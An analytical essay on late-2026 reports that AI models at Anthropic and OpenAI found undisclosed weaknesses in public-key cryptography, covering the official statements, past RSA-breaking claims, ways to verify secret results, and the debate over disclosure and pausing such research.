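Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics" and "have always existed." An ordinary software patch would therefore not remove them. Users would have to switch to another system, or to longer keys if the attack only somewhat reduces the computation needed.

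The second phrase makes clear that AI did not create the weakness, but it adds little else, because every mathematical weakness has always existed. Somebody else could therefore have found this one earlier. Soghoian asks whether the NSA had, and concludes that only people with access to classified information could answer. The question is reasonable because GCHQ discovered RSA before its public inventors did, but that doesn't show that the NSA found the weakness.

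The companies wrote that their researchers had found the weaknesses "separately" but did not specify whether both had found the same one. If they had, each discovery helps confirm the other, and a third laboratory could probably repeat it. If they had found different ones, more than one system may be vulnerable. Whitehouse spoke of "a discovery" and the NSA of "discoveries," but that difference in wording is not enough to settle the question.

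It is also unclear how much of the work the AI did. The Associated Press credited the models with the discovery in *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 2026), but the companies said that researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models." When Anthropic announced its attack on HAWK in July, it described the running time, the cost and the researcher's part in the work. Neither company gave these details this time.

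The companies wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public." This doesn't rule out an attack that is too expensive to use on anyone but a certificate authority or a foreign ministry. Such an attack would also be consistent with the Axios report about what the labs could do with more computing power.

Their clearest claims are that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which "rely on different math principles," and that the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers. Such specific denials are somewhat risky for the companies, because publication of the weaknesses would show if any were false.

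The companies did not identify the affected systems, estimate how much weaker they are or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. They also did not say whether anyone had recovered a real key or forged a signature. The discoveries date from "recent months," and the companies said they were withholding their methods and the exact timing.

The companies' silence about RSA is not evidence that RSA is affected. If RSA is safe, saying so would have calmed many people, but ruling out any system would have helped attackers narrow their search. Because there were only a few candidates, ruling out RSA would have revealed much about which system was affected. The companies had also consulted the government closely about "what to disclose and when," so the government may have chosen some of the omissions.

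Investors also couldn't tell whether the elliptic curves behind bitcoin's signatures were affected, because the companies had not said. The Rupture Brief records that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the statement appeared, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

### Which systems the remedy points to

The companies did name a fix, which gives a clue to the problem. Neither they nor any government has confirmed the inference that follows.

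NIST's post-quantum standards replace RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve systems but not ciphers such as AES, so switching to them would not fix a weakness in AES. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that everyone can address the problem by following the NSA's steps, and that the new standards do not share the weaknesses. These claims make sense only if the weaknesses are in the public-key systems that the standards replace.

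This argument has one gap. The NSA's steps include adopting all of CNSA 2.0, which also requires AES with 256-bit keys, so someone who had found a weakness in AES with 128-bit keys could recommend the same steps. But the companies explained that the new standards use different mathematics, which would be an odd way to recommend a longer key for the same cipher.

The remedy is the same for all of the public-key systems, so it can't be used to tell which of them are affected. An advance in factoring might well extend from RSA to the older form of Diffie-Hellman, since the number field sieve works against both, but not automatically to elliptic curves. "Some of the cryptography that protects the internet" could therefore mean RSA and older Diffie-Hellman, elliptic curves alone, or only certain versions of one system.

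Most of the other evidence points away from RSA. The NSA still accepts RSA as a stopgap, and the two people who spoke to the Financial Times described RSA-2048 as unaffected. Prince's advice points toward RSA, but he would have had reason to give it in either case. Elliptic curves are the more likely candidate, but the public evidence does not rule out RSA.

### Who knew what, and what they stood to gain

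The official statements agree partly because they share a source. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries to the US government. The NSA then briefed the NCSC, and the American agencies consulted the companies before judging the threat. The US and UK findings of no immediate danger are therefore not independent. The NSA is best placed to check the work for itself. As Soghoian notes, it claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country.

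The two companies know the most about this, and they also had strong interests at stake. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, barely two weeks before the statement. Both companies had reason to worry about new rules. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already halted the labs' cryptography research and wanted a "first look" at the findings of any work that continued.

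A company in that position wants its discoveries to seem important enough to justify the research, but not alarming enough to justify a ban. The statement serves both aims, and its last paragraph is largely a defense of such research. This doesn't make it false, and the companies have reasons not to lie. The US government knows what they found, and a listed company that misleads its investors can expect lawsuits. It is reasonable to trust what the two companies stated outright, but to be much more careful with what they only implied.

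The NSA has a different kind of conflict of interest. It protects American communications and also spies on foreign ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that others have not fixed. Many cryptographers distrust it for this reason, although Soghoian considers it the most useful source of technical information in the affair. The NSA recommended RSA to the owners of American classified systems, which would put its own side's secrets at great risk if it knew of an attack and expected foreign rivals to find it too. This weakens the argument, which a suspicious person could make, that the NSA recommends RSA because it can break it.

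The White House had a simpler interest in avoiding panic while AI development continued. Much of the three-agency statement praises American technology companies and the administration's work with them. It also replaces "AI" with "SI," for "Super Intelligence."

Nothing in the BSI's public remarks indicates that anyone had shown it the findings, and independent experts are in a similar position. Soghoian understands that those who have seen the findings are sworn to secrecy, so most of the public commentary comes from people who have not. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official and one of the calmer people Soghoian quotes, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories and that the move to new systems is a strategic priority, not an emergency. Joyce knows how the agency writes, but he did not claim to know what the labs had found.

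### How close a break might be

CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, took the joint statement as good news, concluding that the companies' technology did not seem close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Three days earlier, Geller (2026) had reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

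The experts were right about the public evidence, but Johnson's conclusion goes further than the companies' statements. He acknowledges in the same article that nobody has disclosed whether the findings merely weaken the mathematical assumptions behind the affected systems or "crack them completely." The companies have also restricted access to their results, so even a complete attack that took little computing power might pose no immediate threat while it stayed secret. Readers can therefore infer little from the reassurance about how strong the attack is.

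The companies' own actions support a more worried interpretation. They had planned to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems done sooner. Such a hurried change is expensive and can cause outages. Soghoian compares the wider rush to the upgrades before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. The two companies know exactly what they found, and they decided that moving faster was worth the expense and the risk of outages.

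Still, the two companies may be hurrying more because of what a later model could discover than because of this discovery. A company that has watched its model weaken a widely used system will expect a later model to do better, and the two companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs." They also have unusually valuable secrets to protect, including the models themselves. If they thought outsiders could already forge their certificates, a deadline almost seven months away would be far too late.

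The official record is consistent with an expensive or incomplete attack that its discoverers expect to improve. It is almost as consistent with a practical attack that they hope to keep secret until others have moved to safer systems. The main evidence against a practical attack on RSA is the NSA's advice on root keys, which is much firmer for 3072-bit keys than for the 2048-bit keys in the rumor.

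## Earlier claims of broken encryption and how they ended

Many people claimed before 2026 that they could break RSA, but none showed a break of a properly made 2048-bit key. Schneier (2023), in *Breaking RSA with a Quantum Computer*, wrote that cryptographers hear of supposed breakthroughs from outsiders several times a year, and that the factoring challenge existed to make such people prove their claims. At three a year, there would have been about a hundred false claims since the challenge began in 1991. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, would then give the next claim about a 1% chance of being true.

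That is a fair starting point when a reader knows nothing else about a claim. But serious researchers made some of the failed claims, and a few attacks on other systems were real and surprised experts.

### Claims that failed

On 1 March 2021 Claus Schnorr, a German cryptographer known for the Schnorr signature system, posted a paper on factoring with lattices. Its abstract ended "This destroyes the RSA cryptosystem." Wong (2021) writes in *This destroyes the RSA cryptosystem* that some readers suspected a fake until others confirmed that Schnorr had written it. Two days later Schnorr posted a clearer version, according to *Episode 14* of a cryptography podcast.

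The number field sieve has to search a huge range of numbers for its relations. Schnorr wanted to find them directly. He looked for two products of small primes, u and v, with u very close to v times the public number. The difference between u and that multiple is then small, so it has a good chance of also being a product of small primes, which gives a relation. For the textbook key 3233, u = 3240 = 2³ × 3⁴ × 5 and v = 1 leave a difference of 7. Ducas (2021) explained in *Schnorr's Approach to Factoring via Lattices* that taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so finding u and v becomes a search for a lattice point close to a target.

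Schnorr (2021), in *Fast Factoring Integers by SVP Algorithms, corrected*, claimed that factoring an 800-bit number would take 84 billion arithmetic operations, which a laptop could do in minutes. Factoring a slightly smaller number in 2019 had taken about 1000 core-years. To test this claim, Steve Weis, who would factor the 896-bit challenge number five years later, asked for the factors of the 862-bit one. Tsai (2021), in *Did Schnorr Destroy RSA?*, quotes Weis's warning that without a demonstration, everyone would have to wait for reviewers to check the details. Schnorr never produced the factors, and nobody factored the number until September 2026.

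Léo Ducas, a lattice specialist at the Dutch research institute CWI, programmed the method within days. His notes, *SchnorrGate*, report a thousand trials at each of several number sizes. The trials gave a relation 353 times for 10-bit numbers, 65 times for 20-bit numbers, and never for 40-bit or 400-bit numbers. A laptop can factor a 40-bit number by trial division in a fraction of a second. Ducas acknowledged that his program might contain mistakes, but his results agreed with other people's analysis of the paper. The lattices would have to be much larger than Schnorr had assumed, and searching them would make the method far slower than the sieve.

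Schnorr had worked on the approach since 1991 and had announced fast factoring once before, in 2009. Ducas called the approach "a deep and brilliant idea" that doesn't seem to work. In *No, RSA Is Not Broken*, Schneier (2021) noticed on 12 March that the sentence about destroying RSA no longer appeared in the paper's abstract. The July version restored the sentence and corrected its spelling.

In December 2022 a Chinese team tried to make Schnorr's factoring method work by giving part of the lattice search to a small quantum computer. The team factored a 48-bit number with ten qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and estimated that 372 qubits would be enough to challenge RSA-2048. Estimates for Shor's algorithm were about 20 million qubits, and IBM already had a machine with 433. The team's figure is twice the key length divided by the base-2 logarithm of that length (2 × 2048 / 11),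 a formula that relies on Schnorr's assumption about the size of the lattice.

Schneier at first thought the paper "not obviously wrong." A day later, Aaronson (2023) reviewed it in three words: "No. Just No." He noted that the team admitted in its conclusion that the quantum speedup was "unclear." In March, Grebnev and colleagues described further problems in *Pitfalls of the sublinear QAOA-based factorization algorithm* (2023).

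In July 2023, two Google researchers, Khattar and Yosri, tested the method in *A comment on "Factoring integers with sublinear resources"*. With the quantum step simulated as the team had designed it, the method failed at 63 bits. When they replaced that step with an exhaustive search, which does the same job perfectly, the method factored numbers of up to 70 bits but still failed at 80 bits and above. So a better quantum computer would not have fixed the method, because the flaw was in the part that Schnorr had contributed.

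Ed Gerck's claim was easier to assess. D P (2023), in *Scientist claims to have broken RSA 2048, is this for real?*, copied his announcement to NIST's post-quantum forum on 2 November 2023. Gerck wrote that he had broken RSA-2048 with a form of quantum computing whose basis had been hidden since Pythagoras. He said he had used a phone or a desktop computer, at a cost of less than $1,000. Gutmann (2023), in *Claims of factoring 2048-bit RSA*, thought this detail alone was enough to dismiss the claim. Hallam-Baker (2023), in *Claims of factoring 2048-bit RSA*, added that Gerck had been around cryptography long enough to know he could prove the claim by publishing a factor of a challenge number.

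When a reporter asked for evidence, Gerck replied, "We broke a public RSA-2048. We cannot risk impersonation," as quoted by Kussmaul (2023) in *cryptography Digest, Vol 127, Issue 3*. This is a poor excuse, because a challenge number is nobody's key, so revealing its factors would not help anyone impersonate a key's owner. Alan Woodward, who also commented on the 2026 rumor, read Gerck's paper and found only theory, with doubtful proofs. In coverage reposted by a forum user, dugmeup, Woodward said he would believe the claim once people could send Gerck a public number and get two primes back. The 2048-bit challenge number is still unfactored.

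Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University made a much better claim, about lattices rather than RSA. On 10 April 2024, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) presented a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors, the problem behind ML-KEM. Chen added that it did not break the candidates for NIST's standards, because it worked only if the modulus, the number one divides by to get remainders, was at least roughly the square of the number of unknowns. For 512 unknowns, the modulus would have to be at least about 262,000, but ML-KEM's is 3329.

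Nobody could test the algorithm by running it, because it needed a large quantum computer, so experts had to check the proof. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, called the paper "a serious effort by a serious researcher" and reported that none of the specialists he had asked was ready to give a verdict. A chat server for people checking the proof gained 400 members in two days. Smart, in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, kept a public log of his reading. On 16 April he could not see how some of the conditions on the parameters could hold together, and by the next day Chen had suggested ways around the problem.

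On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the last of the algorithm's nine steps. That step was supposed to yield one equation for the secret, and the algorithm would repeat all nine until it had enough equations to solve, but the error left it with none. Chen added a note the same day saying that the step "contains a bug, which I don't know how to fix" (quoted in Schneier, *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, 2024). In 2016, Lior Eldar and Peter Shor's attempt at a related lattice problem had lasted about a day before Oded Regev found the mistake.

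Smart declared the panic over. But before anyone found the error, Schneier had written that the result did not surprise him, because people had not studied lattice systems enough to be confident in them. The withdrawal did not change that, since one failed attack is little evidence of how hard the problem is. Two and a half years later, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices that is almost as fast in theory.

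### Breaks that surprised experts

In August 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented MD5 collisions, which are pairs of different messages with the same hash, at a conference in California. MD5, designed by RSA's co-inventor Ron Rivest, was one of the most widely used hash functions, and certificate authorities still used it to sign certificates. Because a signature covers only the hash, a signature on one message in a pair is also valid for the other. Finding a collision by trial and error would have taken about 2^64 attempts, but Wang's team found one in about an hour on an IBM supercomputer.

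The first MD5 pairs that Wang's team circulated didn't work because of a mistake about the order of some bytes. The team had a working program, so it was able to compute new pairs within days. Anyone could then hash both messages in a pair and see that the results matched, and cryptographers accepted the break months before the team published its method. Chen's claim rested only on a proof, so the error in it was fatal.

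SIKE was broken just as suddenly. On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced it to a fourth round of evaluation. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack with code. On one processor core, their program recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour and for the largest in less than a day. SIKE's secret was a map between two elliptic curves, and its users had to publish where the map sent certain points. Castryck and Decru used a 1997 theorem to turn this information into a test for guesses about the secret, which let them recover it piece by piece. SIKE's designers soon acknowledged that it was insecure. As with HAWK four years later, much of the mathematics needed for the attack already existed.

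Judging these claims by reputation would have given the wrong answer, since Schnorr was more famous than Castryck or Decru. The real breaks came with an output that older methods could not have produced. The Chinese team also had an output, but it was the factorization of a 48-bit number, which any laptop can do. There was even less evidence for the "JVG algorithm," which Aaronson dismissed in March 2026 in *The "JVG algorithm" is crap*. The algorithm's makers extrapolated from five data points below 17 bits, according to *No One Has Secretly Broken RSA-2048 or RSA-4096*, a commentary from early 2026. Even an impressive-looking output is not enough if the claimant chose the problem. The same commentary describes a supposed factorization of RSA-2048 in which the number had such a simple structure that a calculator could have factored it.

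The age of the target matters too. SIKE's underlying scheme had been public for 11 years when it was broken, and MD5 for 12. Both had already shown weaknesses. Hans Dobbertin found collisions in a central component of MD5 in 1996, and Christophe Petit showed in 2017 that the extra points could break variants of SIKE's scheme with unusual settings. RSA is 49 years old, and since the number field sieve of 1990, nobody has published a fundamentally faster way for ordinary computers to factor a single, properly made key. This makes a sudden break less likely than it was for SIKE, though the warnings about SIKE were much easier to recognize afterwards.

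### Discoveries that stayed secret

Sometimes the people who made an advance kept it secret. James Ellis of GCHQ had worked out by 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. Cocks's version of RSA followed in 1973, and in 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found what is now called Diffie-Hellman, two years before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published it. Diffie heard a rumor about this work and went to see Ellis in 1982, but he had no way to prove it was true until GCHQ confirmed it in 1997.

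In 1974, IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis while designing DES, which became the US encryption standard three years later. An attacker using this technique obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then works out the key from how the encryptions differ. The NSA already knew the technique and asked IBM to keep it secret, which it did. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, an inventor of RSA, rediscovered it and published it in 1990. It defeated several other ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that the designers had chosen the cipher's internal tables to resist this attack.

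Outsiders had noticed in the 1970s that the tables did not look random, and many suspected that the NSA had hidden a back door in them. The agency did know something about the tables, but they made DES stronger. The NSA had also persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough. The short key turned out to be the real weakness, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key in under three days by trying possible keys one after another. Anyone who infers from the NSA's advisory of 2 December 2026 that an algorithm is broken could misread the agency in the same way.

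The closest thing to a secret break in this history was an attack on MD5. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, a spying program whose makers had forged a Microsoft signature. Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, found that they had used an unpublished type of MD5 collision attack. Public collision attacks on MD5 were already eight years old, so the spies had a new way to exploit a known weakness. This list would miss any earlier breaks that stayed secret.

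### How far the comparison holds for 2026

Schnorr, the Chinese team, Gerck and Chen all made claims under their own names, which gave critics something to challenge. Ducas could test Schnorr's method because Schnorr had described it, and Wu and Vidick could find the error in step nine of Chen's algorithm because Chen had published it. In November 2026 nobody had claimed to have factored a particular number, and nobody had posted an algorithm. The RSA rumor therefore lasted for weeks without facing the kind of test that had ended most of the earlier claims, so its persistence is not evidence that it was true. Weis had asked for factors in 2021, but in 2026 his link to CIRG's unpublished statement was enough to heighten the speculation.

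OpenAI and Anthropic are also very different from the outsiders who send cryptographers their claimed breakthroughs. Given the companies' record in mathematics, 1% would be far too low for a factoring result that either announced under its own name, but neither has announced one. That record consists largely of results that others could check, such as proofs, factors and a working attack on HAWK. Anonymous posts on X don't become more credible by mentioning the companies, and even 1% may be too high for them, since they offered less than Gerck, who at least gave his name.

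*No One Has Secretly Broken RSA-2048 or RSA-4096* reports that 100% of public claims have failed and argues that a secret break is close to impossible. A quantum computer with a million qubits would need an unprecedented number of special refrigerators, one with 20 million would use as much electricity as a small power plant produces, and the few people able to build either would stop appearing at conferences. This is convincing evidence against a hidden quantum computer, but almost no evidence against a new algorithm for ordinary computers. An AI company already owns data centers, buys electricity on that scale and employs mathematicians who can't discuss their work, so a factoring discovery there would leave no unusual trace. The failure rate isn't evidence against a secret algorithm either, because it covers only public claims.

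Waiting for proof can also leave a true claim rated too low for years. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) rated the evidence "low" on 28 November and planned to raise the rating only for a published method, a statement from a lab or a demonstration. By the same standard, Diffie's rumor about GCHQ would have stayed at "low" until 1997. The rule is still reasonable for a public tracker, which would otherwise have had to take Gerck seriously. The companies' statement of 5 December would be enough to raise a claim about unspecified cryptography to "mixed," the tracker's next level, but not the claim about RSA.

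## How a secret result could be checked, and whether to publish it

America 2.0 calls a claim about RSA "credible" once outside cryptographers have checked the method or someone has given a repeatable demonstration on a non-trivial key. It calls the claim "confirmed" only when somebody has broken real-size keys in a way that others can repeat. A lab with a working attack could reach at least "credible" through demonstrations, without revealing how the attack works.

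### Factors and signatures

The simplest way to prove the result would be to publish the two primes behind an unsolved RSA challenge number. Suppose the number is 8633. Dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and the following primes turns up a factor on the 24th try, but anyone given 89 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. At 2048 bits, no published method could find the primes in practice, but a phone can still multiply them in a fraction of a second. Publishing the primes also wouldn't reveal how they were found, since they are the same whether they came from the number field sieve, a new algorithm or a lucky guess.

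Factors alone don't always prove that a lab has a new method, because a large AI company could afford to factor a 1024-bit challenge number with existing software. The 2048-bit challenge number is a better test because it is far too large for that software to factor. If a lab produced its factors, the main alternative explanation would be a leak, but RSA Security said it had destroyed the hard drive of the computer that generated the primes.

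One pair of primes also shows little about how much time and computing power an attack takes. Alan Woodward's proposed test for Ed Gerck, in which people send in their own public numbers, would show more. If a lab returned the primes of ten fresh 2048-bit numbers by the next day, that would show the attack was fast enough to use.

A lab could keep the factors secret and instead sign a message with a key that nobody should hold. It could treat the 2048-bit challenge number as a public key and sign a sentence that a skeptic chose. Anyone could then check the signature without learning the primes. The skeptic has to choose the sentence because a signature on an arbitrary number is easy to fake. With the textbook key 3233, for example, anyone can raise 65 to the 17th power modulo 3233, get 2790, and present 65 as a valid signature on 2790 without knowing the private key. A signature from a real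 company's key would get more press coverage but would be weaker evidence, since the lab might have stolen the key.

The signature test also works for elliptic curves, which have no factors to publish. A skeptic could derive a public key from a well-known text, so that nobody knew the matching private key, and ask for a signature that verifies under that public key.

A lab can use these tests to prove that it has a practical attack, but not that it has none. A lab that had an attack and wanted to keep people calm while others replaced their systems would have no reason to demonstrate it. The unfactored 2048-bit challenge number is therefore strong evidence against Gerck's claim, since he wanted people to believe him, but much weaker evidence that a deliberately quiet company has no attack.

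### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Cryptographers invented the technique in the mid-1980s. Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the prover and the checker exchange messages repeatedly, and the checker grows more confident each time.

Small numbers show how this can work. Everyone knows the numbers 3233 and 992, and the prover claims to know a number whose square leaves 992 on division by 3233. (It is 65.) The prover picks a random number, say 100, and announces the remainder of its square, 301. The checker then flips a coin:

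- On heads, the prover reveals 100, and the checker confirms that its square leaves 301.
- On tails, the prover reveals the remainder of 100 × 65, which is 34. The checker confirms that 34² and 301 × 992 leave the same remainder, 1156.

A cheating prover can prepare for heads or tails but not both, so the chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million. The prover uses a new random number each round and never gives both answers, so the checker learns nothing about 65. For a large public number, finding such square roots is as hard as factoring. A lab that passed this test for squares a skeptic chose would show that it could factor the key.

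Google used a more elaborate version for a real cryptanalytic result in March 2026. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the 256-bit curve behind bitcoin's signatures with fewer resources. They published the resources required but not the circuit, which is the list of operations the computer would carry out. One version needs 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that dominate the running time. They estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could finish in minutes, a nearly twentyfold reduction in qubits.

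To back this up, the team wrote a program that ran the secret circuit on about 9,000 random inputs and checked that it correctly added points on the curve, the most computationally demanding step of the attack. Other software then produced a short proof that the circuit had passed and was no larger than the team claimed. The inputs came from a hash of the circuit, so any change to the circuit would have changed the test. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* described the aim as letting others verify the weakness "without providing a roadmap for bad actors."

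The proof had a flaw, however. In April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a forged proof of a circuit that supposedly used no Toffoli gates, and Google's checking software accepted it. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. But anyone who had relied on the proof had been trusting the software, much as they would otherwise have trusted Google's experts.

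The secret lasted about two months. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), who had found the improvement at Google, congratulated André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria on publishing circuits that need similar resources. Schrottenloher had worked out the key ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney expects such secrets to fail in general, because announcing one draws more people to the problem and knowing that a solution exists can make it easier to find. The announcement also tells violent people whom to threaten. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

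Google's secret was unusually easy to guess because the main technique had already been published. A lab might keep its result secret for longer if its model had found something with no published precursor. But the attacks on SIKE and HAWK also drew heavily on known mathematics, so a lab should not count on nobody else being able to work out what it found.

### Results that nobody can demonstrate

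If a lab had a theoretical result that couldn't break real keys, it would have no factors to post. Even a method a million times faster than the sieve would be too slow for the 2048-bit challenge number. The lab could try the method on smaller numbers, but some methods become faster than older ones only at sizes that no computer can handle. Anthropic's lattice attack is an extreme case, since nobody could ever run it against even the smallest version of the standards.

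People then have to check the argument itself. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, noted that people have been convinced by recent AI mathematics through a machine-checkable proof, an example that anyone can compute, or a long review by experts. A machine-checkable proof could in principle stay secret too. Bischoff points out that any verifiable proof has a zero-knowledge version, so a lab could show that a proof checker accepts its theorem without releasing the proof. But estimates of how much computation an attack needs often rest on unproved assumptions, as the usual estimate for the sieve does, and a proof checker can't verify those assumptions.

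For most theoretical results, that leaves confidential review by a group such as CIRG, which will also advise on how to notify the people affected, according to CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*. The group's members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, a co-author of Google's paper. Such reviewers can judge how much computing an attack needs, what assumptions it depends on and which systems it affects, none of which a pair of primes would show.

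The public has to trust the reviewers, though, and a few people reading in private can miss a mistake. Even though Yilei Chen's 2024 lattice paper was public, finding its fatal error took eight days. In their statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned working closely with the US government but did not mention any review by independent cryptographers. A British official has called the discovery valid, but nobody has published an assessment like the one CIRG wrote for the lattice papers.

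### The case for withholding, and its costs

Anthropic and OpenAI argued that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act." They have kept their methods secret, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The other measures would achieve little without these safeguards, because a model that had found a weakness once might find it again for a customer.

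Software security has a similar custom, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. Babbush and colleagues note that the wait is typically a few months, but often longer when the fix involves hardware or technical standards. Replacing a public-key system across the internet takes years, so a long silence would be consistent with the custom. But researchers who follow the custom eventually publish, and the two companies have given no date for publishing anything.

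In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson compared Google's secrecy to that of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists who in 1940 calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needs and did not publish the answer. A country that learned the figure would still have needed enormous factories to make a bomb, whereas someone who learned a fast factoring method for ordinary computers would need little else to use it. A leak or rediscovery of such a method would therefore do more harm.

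Google also withheld less than OpenAI and Anthropic. Babbush and colleagues argued that the computing resources needed for an attack must be public, because people who overestimate them will put off replacing their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed neither the resources needed nor the name of the affected system. They had a better excuse than Google would have had, because naming a system that people believed to be sound would show attackers where to look, whereas everyone already knew that a quantum computer could break elliptic curves. But they could have published the minimum resources an attack would need without naming the system, and outsiders would have learned much more about the risk from that than from "not an immediate threat".

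Without such details, people guessed. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that the announcements in early December had increased concern that the threat had already arrived.

Habitual secrecy would make this worse. According to realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"*, Justin Drake, who also co-wrote Google's paper, advised people to assume from now on that the best algorithms "will be censored," and said that a blackout in academic publications would be "a tell-tale sign." The RSA rumor began with that kind of inference from a gap in OpenAI's list of papers.

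### Fourteen days for the lattice papers

Anthropic shared its lattice drafts with several members of CIRG on 16 November and published the papers 14 days later, on the same day that CIRG released its assessment. Anyone could then read the full method and an independent estimate of what it would cost to use.

The undisclosed weaknesses were handled very differently. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios report, dates the labs' private warnings to the government to the summer. The public heard nothing official until 2 December, and the companies are still withholding even the exact dates of discovery.

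The lattice attack was safe to publish because nobody could carry it out. The companies are handling the other findings very differently, which suggests that somebody thinks these could help an attacker, now or after further work. This is only modest evidence, because the government had a say in what to disclose and may have preferred silence anyway.

Even 14 days was long enough for the rumors to spread. Aaronson wondered why Anthropic had not released the papers once people started talking. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, thought instead that everyone else should have waited patiently. She also found it somewhat ironic that CIRG, a group formed to give measured advice, had set off more speculation by announcing its existence.

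Knodel's argument is stronger. Without CIRG's estimate, the first headlines would have been about a fast quantum attack on the new standards, and few readers could have told that it was useless in practice. But her advice depends on people knowing that an explanation is coming soon, and nobody can promise that for the other findings. VandeHei writes that the summer's secret held for months. Fewer outsiders probably knew about it, which would also mean fewer independent experts had checked it.

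### Whether the labs should stop looking

In the Fortune article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, published on 4 December, Shafi Goldwasser (2026), a Turing Award winner and co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, distinguishes holding back a discovery from slowing down research. She supports responsible disclosure, especially when people need time to assess a weakness and fix it, but opposes slowing legitimate research. She argues that people trust today's systems because researchers have spent decades attacking them in the open. She also argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of labs, and that adversaries can still make similar discoveries if the labs slow down.

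Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her the next day to defend their own testing. Her argument only partly supports them, because she was praising open inquiry and independent peer review, and the companies' secret internal tests provide neither.

By then the testing had apparently stopped. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic had been holding off on such work since October and that Google had nearly stopped its own in November. OpenAI had paused too. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the rules might also limit commercial users' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

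The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been developed. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might take the labs' work and build on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, thinks the government should decide, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying much the same. Mowshowitz estimates that a pause would gain between a few months and a year or two.

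Critics doubt that keeping such a result secret would help much. Christopher Soghoian told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math," a remark Constantin (2026) used in the headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs*. Mowshowitz replies that governments have regulated mathematics for decades. He also quotes the investor Nic Carter, who expects downloadable Chinese models to make the same discoveries six to nine months later and doubts that China would disclose them responsibly. Mowshowitz thinks the delay would be closer to a year.

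If they are roughly right, other developers will match Anthropic's October 2026 models sometime between April and October 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing their own systems in the first half of 2027, so a pause might protect them. It would protect everyone else less, since others have longer schedules. Germany's plans, for example, allow until 2035 to finish the replacement.

A pause on finding attacks would also slow work on RSA's replacements, because it would get in the way of testing them. Altman pointed out that people who design a new system have to look for attacks on it, and that those attacks can often be applied to older systems. Green argued in July, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that there could be no better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, because the world is just now choosing its new systems and could gain real confidence in them.

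CIRG has asked the labs to report which systems resisted attack, and after how much effort. Such a report would help with this choice, but a complete list would reveal the weak system by omission, so the request is hard to reconcile with keeping that system's name secret. The labs could avoid the problem by reporting only on the replacements. They have partly done so by saying that their undisclosed findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but they haven't said how much effort they put into using their models to attack those standards.

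## What the episode changes for those who still use RSA

Governments and companies had begun to retire RSA long before the November rumor. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), security researcher Steven Bellovin recounts that in 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves, which are more efficient and have shorter keys. Ten years later, worried about quantum computers, it advised those who had not yet moved to save their money and prepare for quantum-resistant systems instead. If the suspicions about 256-bit curves are right, organizations that kept RSA despite the 2005 advice may now be better off than those that switched.

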